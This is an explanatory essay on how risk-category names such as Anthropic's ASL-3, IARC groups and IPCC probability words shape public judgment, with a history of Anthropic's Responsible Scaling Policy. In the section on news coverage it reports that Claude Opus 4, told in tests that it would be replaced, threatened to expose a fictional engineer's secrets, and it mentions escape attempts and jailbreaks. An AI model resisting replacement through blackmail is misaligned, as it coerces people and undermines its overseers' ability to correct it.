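# How category names in AI risk frameworks shape the judgments people draw from them

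## What a category name adds to a measurement

AI risk frameworks sort AI models, or particular uses of AI, into categories according to the harm they could do, and attach duties to each category. Governments write some of these frameworks into law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses. AI developers also publish their own, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used "AI Safety Levels" such as ASL-3 in its policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses "High" and "Critical".

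Each of these names has a technical or legal definition. Most people see only the name, in a headline or a company announcement, and draw their conclusions from the word. Some of those conclusions go well beyond the definition. Experiments can show how far a name can shift a judgment, and much of the useful evidence comes from climate science and medicine, where researchers have for years compared readers' interpretations of terms with their definitions.

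### The parts of a classification

A classification of this kind has five parts. The measurement is the test result, estimate or count on which the classification is based. A threshold is the point on the measurement, or the stated condition, at which a case moves into another category. The category is the set of cases that the framework treats alike, and the category name is the word, number or colour that identifies it. The response is the duty or safeguard that the category triggers.

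Suppose a regulator has testers repeatedly ask an AI model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and measures the share of attempts in which the model gives usable help. The regulator sets thresholds at 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Measurement: share of attempts that yield usable help | Category name | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Low | None |
| 1% to below 10% | Moderate | The developer publishes the result |
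| 10% to below 50% | High | The developer restricts access to the model |
| 50% or more | Severe | The developer may not release the model |

A model that scores 9% is "Moderate" and one that scores 11% is "High", though they differ by only two percentage points. A model that scores 49% is also "High", though it is 38 points above the one at 11%. Anyone who hears only the names will suppose that the models at 9% and 11% differ in some important way and that the models at 11% and 49% are much the same. Chance can also determine the name. If testers make 100 attempts with a model whose true rate of giving usable help is exactly 10%, it will do so nine times or fewer, and so be named "Moderate", in about 45% of test runs.

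The regulator still needs a threshold, because it has to decide whether a developer must restrict access, and that decision is yes or no even though the measurement is continuous. For that purpose the models at 11% and 49% are alike, since the same rule applies to both. Problems arise when people use the category name for purposes the regulator did not intend, such as judging how dangerous a model is or comparing two models from different companies.

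Keeping the parts separate also helps explain why a judgment changed. If the regulator renames "High" as "Level 3" but keeps the measurement and thresholds the same, that is relabelling, and any resulting change in what people think of the model at 11% is a label effect. If the regulator instead moves the threshold from 10% to 12%, the model at 11% drops to "Moderate" and is no longer restricted, so people who change their minds about it may be reacting to the new rule. When both changes happen at once, we can't tell from the public's reaction which one was responsible. An experiment can separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed.

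### Four ways to misread a name

Readers need to know whether a number such as 11% is a lot before they can judge whether it is good or bad. When a regulator labels it "high" on a scale of danger, readers adopt the regulator's evaluation along with the fact.

Category names can help people use a measurement. Patients often receive numbers they cannot use without assistance (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, 2008). In four experiments reported in the journal article *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), the researchers added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of health information to show where a figure fell between good and bad. People then made more use of the quality-of-care figures in their judgments, and those less at ease with numbers relied less on a mood unrelated to the choice. The effect held across varied groups of adults. This is the best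 argument for category names, because without them some people hardly use the measurement. But the researchers added lines and labels together, so the result does not separate the effect of the words from the effect of seeing the thresholds. Using a number more also does not mean using it well, since readers would presumably rely just as much on boundaries drawn in the wrong places.

Names also imply a place in an order. "Level 3" leads people to expect a Level 2 and perhaps a Level 4. The steps can differ greatly in size, though people naturally assume they are similar. On the invented scale, "Moderate" covers nine percentage points and "High" covers forty. A reader who has never seen the table also cannot know whether anything lies above "High".

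Many readers will also take "High" to mean higher than usual, although the regulator's thresholds are absolute. If most models on the market scored 30%, a model at 11% would be safer than average and still be "High". Fielden, Brown and colleagues (2017) found this habit in *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide*, a review of qualitative studies covering 629 women. Few of the women thought about their risk as a probability; in one study, only 2 of 24 gave anything like "one in three". Most placed themselves in a named category, sometimes a point on a scale, such as "high risk", and sometimes an explicit comparison, such as "no higher than anyone else". Their categories were generally realistic, and in one study the women who carried a cancer-related gene mutation wanted health professionals to give them risk labels. So if frameworks dropped the names, people would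 probably supply their own rather than start using probabilities.

The hardest misreading to notice is a mistake about what a category name refers to. "High" could describe the model, the danger it poses, the strength of the evidence about that danger, or the developer's precautions. A reader who picks the wrong one may understand every word of an announcement and still believe something false.

The standard example comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's specialised cancer body. In October 2015, a working group of 22 experts from 10 countries classified red meat as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A) and processed meat, such as ham and sausages, as "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1), the group that also includes tobacco. UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) reproduces the agency's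 announcement of these classifications.

IARC's groups grade the strength of evidence, and Group 1 means that the evidence of a link to cancer in humans is convincing, whatever the size of the effect. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) states that the groups do not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* notes that tobacco and processed meat share a group even though smoking is far more dangerous than bacon. In IARC's *What is the outcome of the Volume 114 evaluation?*, Kurt Straif, who headed the classification programme, described the risk from processed meat as small and put the increase at under 20% for someone who eats about 50 grams a day. This increase is relative, so a person whose chance of the disease was 5% to begin with would have a chance of less than 6%. Straif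 added that the risk was still important for public health because so many people eat processed meat.

The word "probably" in "probably carcinogenic" expresses how confident the experts are that meat can cause cancer at all, but readers can easily mistake it for the chance of getting cancer. The sequence 1, 2A, 2B also looks like a ranking of danger.

An experiment on mobile phones suggests that explaining the difference between hazard and risk may not be enough to keep readers from confusing them. *Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) compared texts that identified a hazard (whether something can cause harm) with texts that gave a full risk assessment (how much harm, at what exposure). Most readers took either text for a risk assessment, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food safety report.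 The report offers more than one explanation. People may equate hazard with risk, so that "possibly carcinogenic" sounds true of any amount of phone use. But the hazard text also used the word "risk" often, so readers may have been following its wording.

### Probability words and the numbers behind them

It is hard to measure exactly how wrong a reader is about an IARC category, because "strength of evidence" has no unit. The error is easier to measure with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These reports express probabilities in fixed terms defined in a published table: "very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. An experimenter can ask readers what probability they think a term means and check their answers against the table.

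Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, interpreted the panel's probability words. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and used a slider to give the probability they thought the authors meant, along with the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. A control group saw only the words. A second group could click a button at any time to open the panel's table of numerical ranges for the words. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, and one of these groups saw narrower ranges than the panel's own.

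Readers interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel's definitions. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70% in a sentence about past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Having the table a click away helped only a little, with the share of people whose whole range for "very likely" fit the definition at 3% in the control group and 6% in the group with the table. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more. It cut the share of best estimates that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%, and the medians also moved.

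| Word | IPCC definition | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader made no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". About 64% of readers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, and adding numbers reduced this only to 50%. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which category is worse from a sequence of words alone.

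Double negatives may have exaggerated the problem at the low end. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one, for instance that it was unlikely that cyclones would not become more intense, and a reader who loses track of the negatives will give a high number. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, and readers' estimates were also pulled towards the middle at the high end, where double negatives can't explain it.

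Readers also responded to the specific numbers, not just to the presence of a number beside the word. People who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. Their ranges for "very likely" were 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the panel's wide range.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that repeated the comparison around the world, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. One group saw the words and the panel's table, and the other saw words and numbers together. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, 27% of readings were correct with words alone and 40% with numbers added. The gain was largest for the most extreme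 words, where Fordham University, Budescu's employer, says correct readings doubled.

The gain was 13 percentage points, about the same as the 12 found in the Illinois experiment. Both results support printing the number, but most readers in the larger study still gave a wrong answer after seeing a phrase such as "greater than 90%" in the sentence. Perhaps some of them disbelieved the panel, or gave their own view of the climate when asked for the authors' view. In either case, printing a number does not remove the effect of the word next to it.

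Budescu says people overwhelmingly prefer to communicate uncertainty in words and avoid exact figures because those can suggest a precision nobody has. He proposes keeping the words, always printing a range with them, and moving the thresholds to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues used answers from American participants to work out the ranges that best matched everyday use of the four words, then checked those ranges against answers from British and Australian participants. About 40% of readings fit the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's own.

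Some of that improvement is arithmetic, because the panel's ranges for the extreme words are narrow and a wider range will include more answers whatever people think. The idea also works badly in a framework whose categories trigger required responses. The IPCC can redefine "very likely" without changing what anyone must do. A regulator who moved a threshold from 10% to 20% because people think "high" sounds like 20% would be fixing a problem of vocabulary by releasing some developers from their duties. Changing the name would be simpler and would leave the safeguards unchanged.

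Two phrases that convey similar probabilities can lead readers to different conclusions about whether scientists agree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 participants on phrases such as "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility". In one experiment, with 481 people in the United Kingdom, readers took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility" (24% on average, against 19%). Yet 48% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, against 22% for "a small possibility". In another experiment, which put the phrases in newspaper headlines, people judged that fewer scientists would agree with an "unlikely" forecast. The difference was large for a forecast of rising temperatures and slight for one of falling rainfall.

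People often misread IARC's grades of evidence as sizes of risk. Readers here made the reverse mistake, taking a probability as a description of the state of the evidence. Defining the measurement clearly does not prevent this mistake, since readers understood the probability about equally well under both phrases.

Juanchich and colleagues presented 802 people with a forecast of 3 °C of warming and varied the wording. The wording changed how much agreement participants perceived among scientists but left their level of concern about the same. A name that changes one judgment may not change another, so it matters which judgment an experimenter asks about.

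### Names and colours for AI systems

Research on AI has also tested names, though mostly names for the technology. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "robot", with no further description. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system" and more humanlike than most of the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variation in how competent it seemed. The term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 specific tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the weather.

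In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. In one version a system assigned a worker named Chris to check a piece of machinery in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his calls at a customer service centre. Within each version, only the term for the system changed, and some participants read "a manager" instead. People trusted decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence", and considered them fairer overall. They also trusted a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". A longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the term.

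How people rated a term depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for evaluating Chris's calls and the worst for assigning him work. The choice of term also determined whether the experiment confirmed an earlier one by Lee, who had used "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between a system and a human manager for assigning work. Langer and colleagues found the same with "computer program" and "robot", but with "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and two other terms, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

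Readers' responses to names may be partly reasonable. "Robot" and "statistical model" bring different machines to mind, and a person who knows only the term has reason to use it as a clue. So does someone who knows only that a model is "High". The null result on the 13 tasks suggests that the name may matter less when the question is about concrete performance. Langer and colleagues instead propose that the comparison with a human led participants to read every term as "not a human". The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

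*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) covers ordered categories, which are closer to what risk frameworks use. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had none. Pfeuffer told participants that the colours reflected seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, but had paired labels with products at random, without any measurements or thresholds.

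Even so, trust, acceptance, the intention to use a product and the price people would pay all rose from red to yellow to green, while opinions of the brand did not change. Participants had good reason to believe that the label meant something, so their reaction was sensible. But it shows that the public can respond to a classification after seeing very little of it. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the colours, which does not support the hope that better-informed readers will look past a label.

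More surprisingly, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer had found the same in an earlier study that showed all the unlabelled products first. The new experiment mixed them in with the labelled ones, where the missing label was easy to see. Pfeuffer interprets the result as a bias towards the middle when information is missing, and argues that such labels should be compulsory. If the finding carries over from fridges to AI risk frameworks, the public may assume that a model nobody has assessed would get a middling result.

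Langer and colleagues varied the name of a technology, and Pfeuffer varied the grade of a product. Neither experiment tested what people conclude from "ASL-3", "High" or "high-risk". A direct test would give every participant the same result, say the model at 11%, and vary only whether it is labelled "High", "Level 3" or nothing. Participants would then judge separately how dangerous the model is, how strong the evidence is, and what the developer should do, since a name could change any one of these answers without changing the others. Medical researchers have already run trials with this design, varying only the name of a low-risk cancer.

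## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and the biosafety levels they copied

"AI Safety Level 3" could refer to a dangerous model, an amount of danger or a set of precautions. Anthropic now uses it only for precautions, but it used the term more loosely in its first policy, and journalists kept using the older senses after the definition changed. Anthropic had loosely modelled its levels on biosafety levels, which laboratories use for work with dangerous germs, and biosafety specialists had already encountered the same confusion.

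### Biosafety levels and risk groups

Biosafety has traditionally used two scales, both numbered from 1 to 4. Risk groups grade the organism, from microbes that are unlikely to make anyone ill in Group 1 to those such as the Ebola virus in Group 4. Biosafety levels grade the laboratory's precautions, from handwashing and ordinary benches at level 1 to sealed rooms with filtered air at level 4.

A Group 3 organism often belongs in a Level 3 laboratory, as the matching numbers suggest, but the risk also depends on what people do with the organism. Growing a virus in large quantities is much riskier than running a molecular test on a patient's sample, which doesn't require growing the virus, even though its risk group is the same in both cases. In the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), WHO acknowledged that describing both scales in earlier editions had led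 to the "misconception" that an organism's risk group corresponds directly to a laboratory's biosafety level. Staff competence also matters. WHO cites a review of recent laboratory infections that traced most of them to human factors rather than faulty equipment.

WHO replaced both scales with three sets of precautions in the fourth edition, according to the Autonomous University of Barcelona's notice *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). "Core requirements" apply to all work with biological agents, even where the risk is minimal. A laboratory may need "heightened control measures" when a risk assessment finds that the core requirements are not enough, and "maximum containment measures" for very high-risk work, especially where an escape could be catastrophic. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from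 the biosafety association ABSA, places topics from levels 2 and 3 under heightened control measures and equates level 4 with maximum containment measures.

The new names are clearer, since "heightened control measures" would be hard to mistake for a kind of virus and has no number to match with a number on another scale. But WHO also now expects laboratories to choose precautions by assessing the particular job, so if staff mix up organisms and precautions less often than before, the new procedure may be the reason. Laboratories in the United States and elsewhere still use the numbers. People who assess offenders have moved in the opposite direction, from "high risk" to numbered levels, so it isn't obvious that switching to words fixes the faults of numbers.

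### What "ASL" has referred to

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

In that version "ASL" referred both to models and to safeguards, whereas biologists use separate numbers for the virus and the room. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) quotes a sentence from it in which Anthropic promised to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In the same sentence, Anthropic described ASL-2 as "current system" and ASL-3 as "next level of risk", so the levels stood for both a system and an amount of risk.

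In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean only a group of technical and operational safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It called the conditions that a model might meet "Capability Thresholds". The company also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, one of these conditions, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first set. "ASL-3" in 2023 and "ASL-3" in 2025 therefore differ in what the term refers to as well as in the thresholds involved.

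In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each next level in advance, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be very good at biology but poor at automating research, and no single level would suit it, because the levels were designed as if dangerous abilities would arrive together.

The next change altered what ASL-3 meant without changing the name. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through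 a stolen copy. That may well be right, but when Anthropic announced, eight days after the change took effect, that it was applying ASL-3, someone who had learned the term in April could not tell from the name that it now covered less.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dated February, was a complete rewrite, and its contents page lists the levels in an appendix, "Notes on ASLs". In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it still uses the levels to describe safeguards on existing models, and promises, for instance, to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". For future models it no longer lists required controls by level, and instead asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. The updates between these two versions covered other matters, such as outside review. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic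 (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

### Claude Opus 4 as a precautionary classification

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It placed the model in the higher category as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger, though it had not shown that the danger existed. OpenAI has used its own "High" category in the same way.

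Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needs the higher standard if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Suppose the regulator with the 10% threshold for "High" adopted a similar rule. A model that gave usable help in 7 out of 100 attempts would score below the threshold. But a model whose true rate was exactly 10% would give usable help 7 times or fewer in about 21% of such tests, so a cautious regulator would call the model that scored 7% "High" anyway. The category would then include both models that had scored 40% and models that had not been shown to be far enough below 10%.

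Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, Perrigo reported for TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It had ruled out a need for safeguards beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4 and decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, could stay under ASL-2. But it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold that requires ASL-3, and it wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that the model had not.

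Anthropic describes its decision as "proactive" and as something its policy allowed. This is a little awkward, because under the rule in the same announcement, being unable to place Opus 4 safely below the threshold would have made ASL-3 compulsory. Both can be true if Anthropic decided before it finished testing, which seems to be what happened. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the standard after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need it, because it expected one of its next models to come closer to the threshold.

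The safeguards were narrow. One part was meant to stop people misusing the model, and the other to stop anyone stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first part dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Separate AI systems monitored users' inputs and the model's answers, and blocked material that could help someone through the long process of making such a weapon. Anthropic did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It focused on universal jailbreaks, tricks that get round a model's safeguards and open up a whole class of forbidden answers, rather than trying to stop every jailbreak. The second part consisted of more than 100 security controls against attackers such as skilled criminal groups. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that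 copying something as large as a model's weights would take long enough for staff to notice.

### How news reports described ASL-3

TIME's headline correctly described Opus 4 as triggering stricter safeguards. Other outlets wrote as though Anthropic had rated how dangerous the model was. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it had classified the model as Level 3 on a "four-point scale", meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". The American Bazaar, whose report shares whole phrases with the Axios article, went further and called the model "a level three risk".

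Presenting the scale as having four levels is also a mistake. A reader who hears "Level 3 of 4" will place the model one step from the top, but Anthropic had left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined, so nobody could say whether the scale had a top or how far ASL-3 was from it.

Several reports also tied ASL-3 to the wrong behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 acted as an assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and in 84% of the simulations it threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's secrets. Digital Watch's *Anthropic flags serious risks in the latest Claude Opus 4 AI model* described this test and the model's early willingness to write about bioweapons, then gave "these vulnerabilities" as part of the reason for ASL-3, "a category denoting elevated risk". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* correctly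 described ASL-3 as a set of safeguards against CBRN misuse, but its opening sentence said that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests revealed blackmail and escape attempts. None of the ASL-3 deployment measures was meant to prevent blackmail. Readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it had found the model scheming, when the company was worried about CBRN misuse, a risk it had not confirmed.

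Some journalists used an outdated definition of ASL-3. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* defined it as systems that significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. That was close to Anthropic's 2023 definition, which the company had dropped seven months before Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. It had introduced ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", and in its launch announcement it wrote that Sonnet 4 would have "the same safety level" as Sonnet 3.7, which makes the level sound like a property of the model. One careful reader who commented on Lovely's article was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and a model that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Under the definition in force, ASL-3 was a standard for the company to meet, so no model could reach it. Lovely also wrote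 of Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3", although he correctly reported that the step was precautionary.

These are only a few articles, and they show what journalists wrote, not what their readers came to believe. Still, most of the mistakes involve describing a level of precautions as a level of danger.

### Reading a safety level backwards

Crouse (2025) instead treated the same news as a story about protection, under the headline *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. This reading is natural because people know safety ratings from cars, where five stars are better than three, so "safety level 3" sounds safer than "safety level 2". Opus 4 would then be the safer of the two models Anthropic released that day, whereas on the Axios reading it was the more dangerous.

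WHO's manual calls the risk of an activity without any precautions its initial risk, and the risk that remains with them its residual risk. A higher ASL normally means that the company thinks the initial risk is higher, or cannot show that it is low. It also means stronger safeguards. Members of the public most want to know the residual risk, but they can't tell it from the ASL number alone, because it could be higher or lower than at the level below, depending on how well the safeguards work. Visitors to a Level 4 laboratory can't judge the residual risk from its number either, because the laboratory holds the most dangerous viruses and also has the strongest containment.

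A plainer name, such as "Safeguard set 3", would remove one of the two errors. Like WHO's "heightened control measures", it clearly refers to the safeguards, so few people would take it for a rating of the model. People would probably still infer that a model needing the third set is more dangerous than one needing the second, which is reasonable as a rough guess about initial risk. But they could not learn from any name of this kind whether the company had found a danger or had only failed to rule one out.

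### Numbers that look as if they match

By the spring of 2025, Anthropic's policy contained several numbered names that referred to different things. RAND, a research organisation, had another scale, from SL1 to SL5, for how well a developer protects its model weights against theft.

| Name | Referent | Safeguards it went with |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | A set of safeguards | Itself |
| CBRN-3 | A model's ability to give significant help with weapons to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 |
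| AI R&D-4 | A model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security |
| RAND SL4 | Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights | ASL-4 security |

CBRN-3 called for ASL-3, which encourages people to treat the two as one thing, just as biologists used to equate the risk group with the biosafety level. That was wrong for Opus 4, which had ASL-3 safeguards without a finding that it had passed CBRN-3. The pattern also suggests that AI R&D-4 called for ASL-4 security, but it called for ASL-3 security. The numbers match again in the last row. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, says that RAND's SL4 was what the old policy had called the ASL-4 security standard. Numbers that match most of the time are probably worse for readers than unrelated numbers, because they encourage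 guessing.

A company can also respond to a possible danger without using the category name, as Anthropic did with AI R&D-4. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It conceded that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus did some of the higher category's extra work for a model it kept out of that category, whereas it had applied the higher category to Opus 4 without a positive finding. People who follow only the names would think Opus 4 had alarmed the company more than Opus 4.6.

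Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the thresholds' numbers with descriptive names, such as "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and "Automated R&D in key domains". These names are harder to fit into a headline and much harder to confuse with a set of safeguards. As WHO did with its manual, Anthropic changed the substance at the same time. Williams and Freund point out that it merged the two research thresholds into one, roughly the more demanding of the two, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks.

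### Two meanings of "catastrophic risk"

A descriptive name can still mislead if the law uses the same words in a different sense. In a footnote to its policy on "catastrophic risk", Anthropic explains that it uses the term "in its plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" broadly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An attack that killed 100 people with a model's help could easily meet that definition. Such an attack would be dreadful, but it would come nowhere near destabilising the world.

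So a model's catastrophic risk could be low under the policy's definition but not under the law's. Anthropic covers the legal definition in separate compliance documents, which is a reasonable way to keep a voluntary policy readable. But readers need a footnote to learn that the definitions differ, and most people who see "catastrophic risk" in a news report will have read neither the footnote nor the statute.

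### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic said it restricted the levels to present safeguards because a specific list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It could not say years ahead which tests would reveal a danger or which safeguards would be enough. When it published the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave another reason, which concerns precautionary classification. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to argue that it was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies are finished, more powerful models are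 already available.

In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it asked others to do the same. This is a drawback of classifying by precaution. "ASL-3" sounds like a finding, so it draws attention, but a company that uses that attention to persuade others has to admit that it has not found anything definite. The safeguards are just as effective either way, but the name becomes less useful as a warning, and would become even less useful if every new model were put in the higher category for lack of proof.

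The empty levels above were also a problem. RAND describes SL5, the security needed against the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its system of levels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but it declined because this would defeat the purpose. It deserves some credit for that, because readers would have kept seeing the same reassuring names. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

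The critics worry that outsiders lost a visible commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaces this language with published safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

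Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, but the promise to do so made it harder to release a model without adequate safeguards, because everyone would have noticed. They think people would not react the same way if Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk was unacceptable and then justified the release. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

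But they note that a footnote to the old promise always allowed an exception if competitors were less careful. Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and it has not lowered any existing safeguard. The old arrangement also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly measures or a halt. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they understand why some people lost trust, since Anthropic had let its commitment appear more binding than it was.

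The numbered levels probably contributed to that appearance. Levels numbered 2, 3 and 4 look like a plan, even if nobody has written down what happens at 4. But the names also helped critics. Lovely could ask in May 2025 where the definition of ASL-4 was because Anthropic had named the level and promised to define it. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current one did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also included tests to warn that a model was getting close. It is easier for an outsider to have that argument about a named level than about a requirement that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

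Anthropic's threshold for automated research has no level name. It is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress to run at double its normal rate because AI is doing the research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that there was no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was days away from selling shares, which explains why the disclosure appeared in the prospectus, so the lack of a level name was not necessarily the reason it was made so quietly. Still, in May 2025 an unconfirmed possibility with a level attached had made headlines around the world.

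The determination also differs from a precautionary one, because Anthropic said that it expected the acceleration, not just that it could not rule it out. It based this expectation on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

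Models can also cross the threshold while the risk from them remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's evidence on models from July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an "early warning threshold". METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, against a threshold of 2, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. "Early warning" is a good name for such a threshold because it implies that any harm is still to come.

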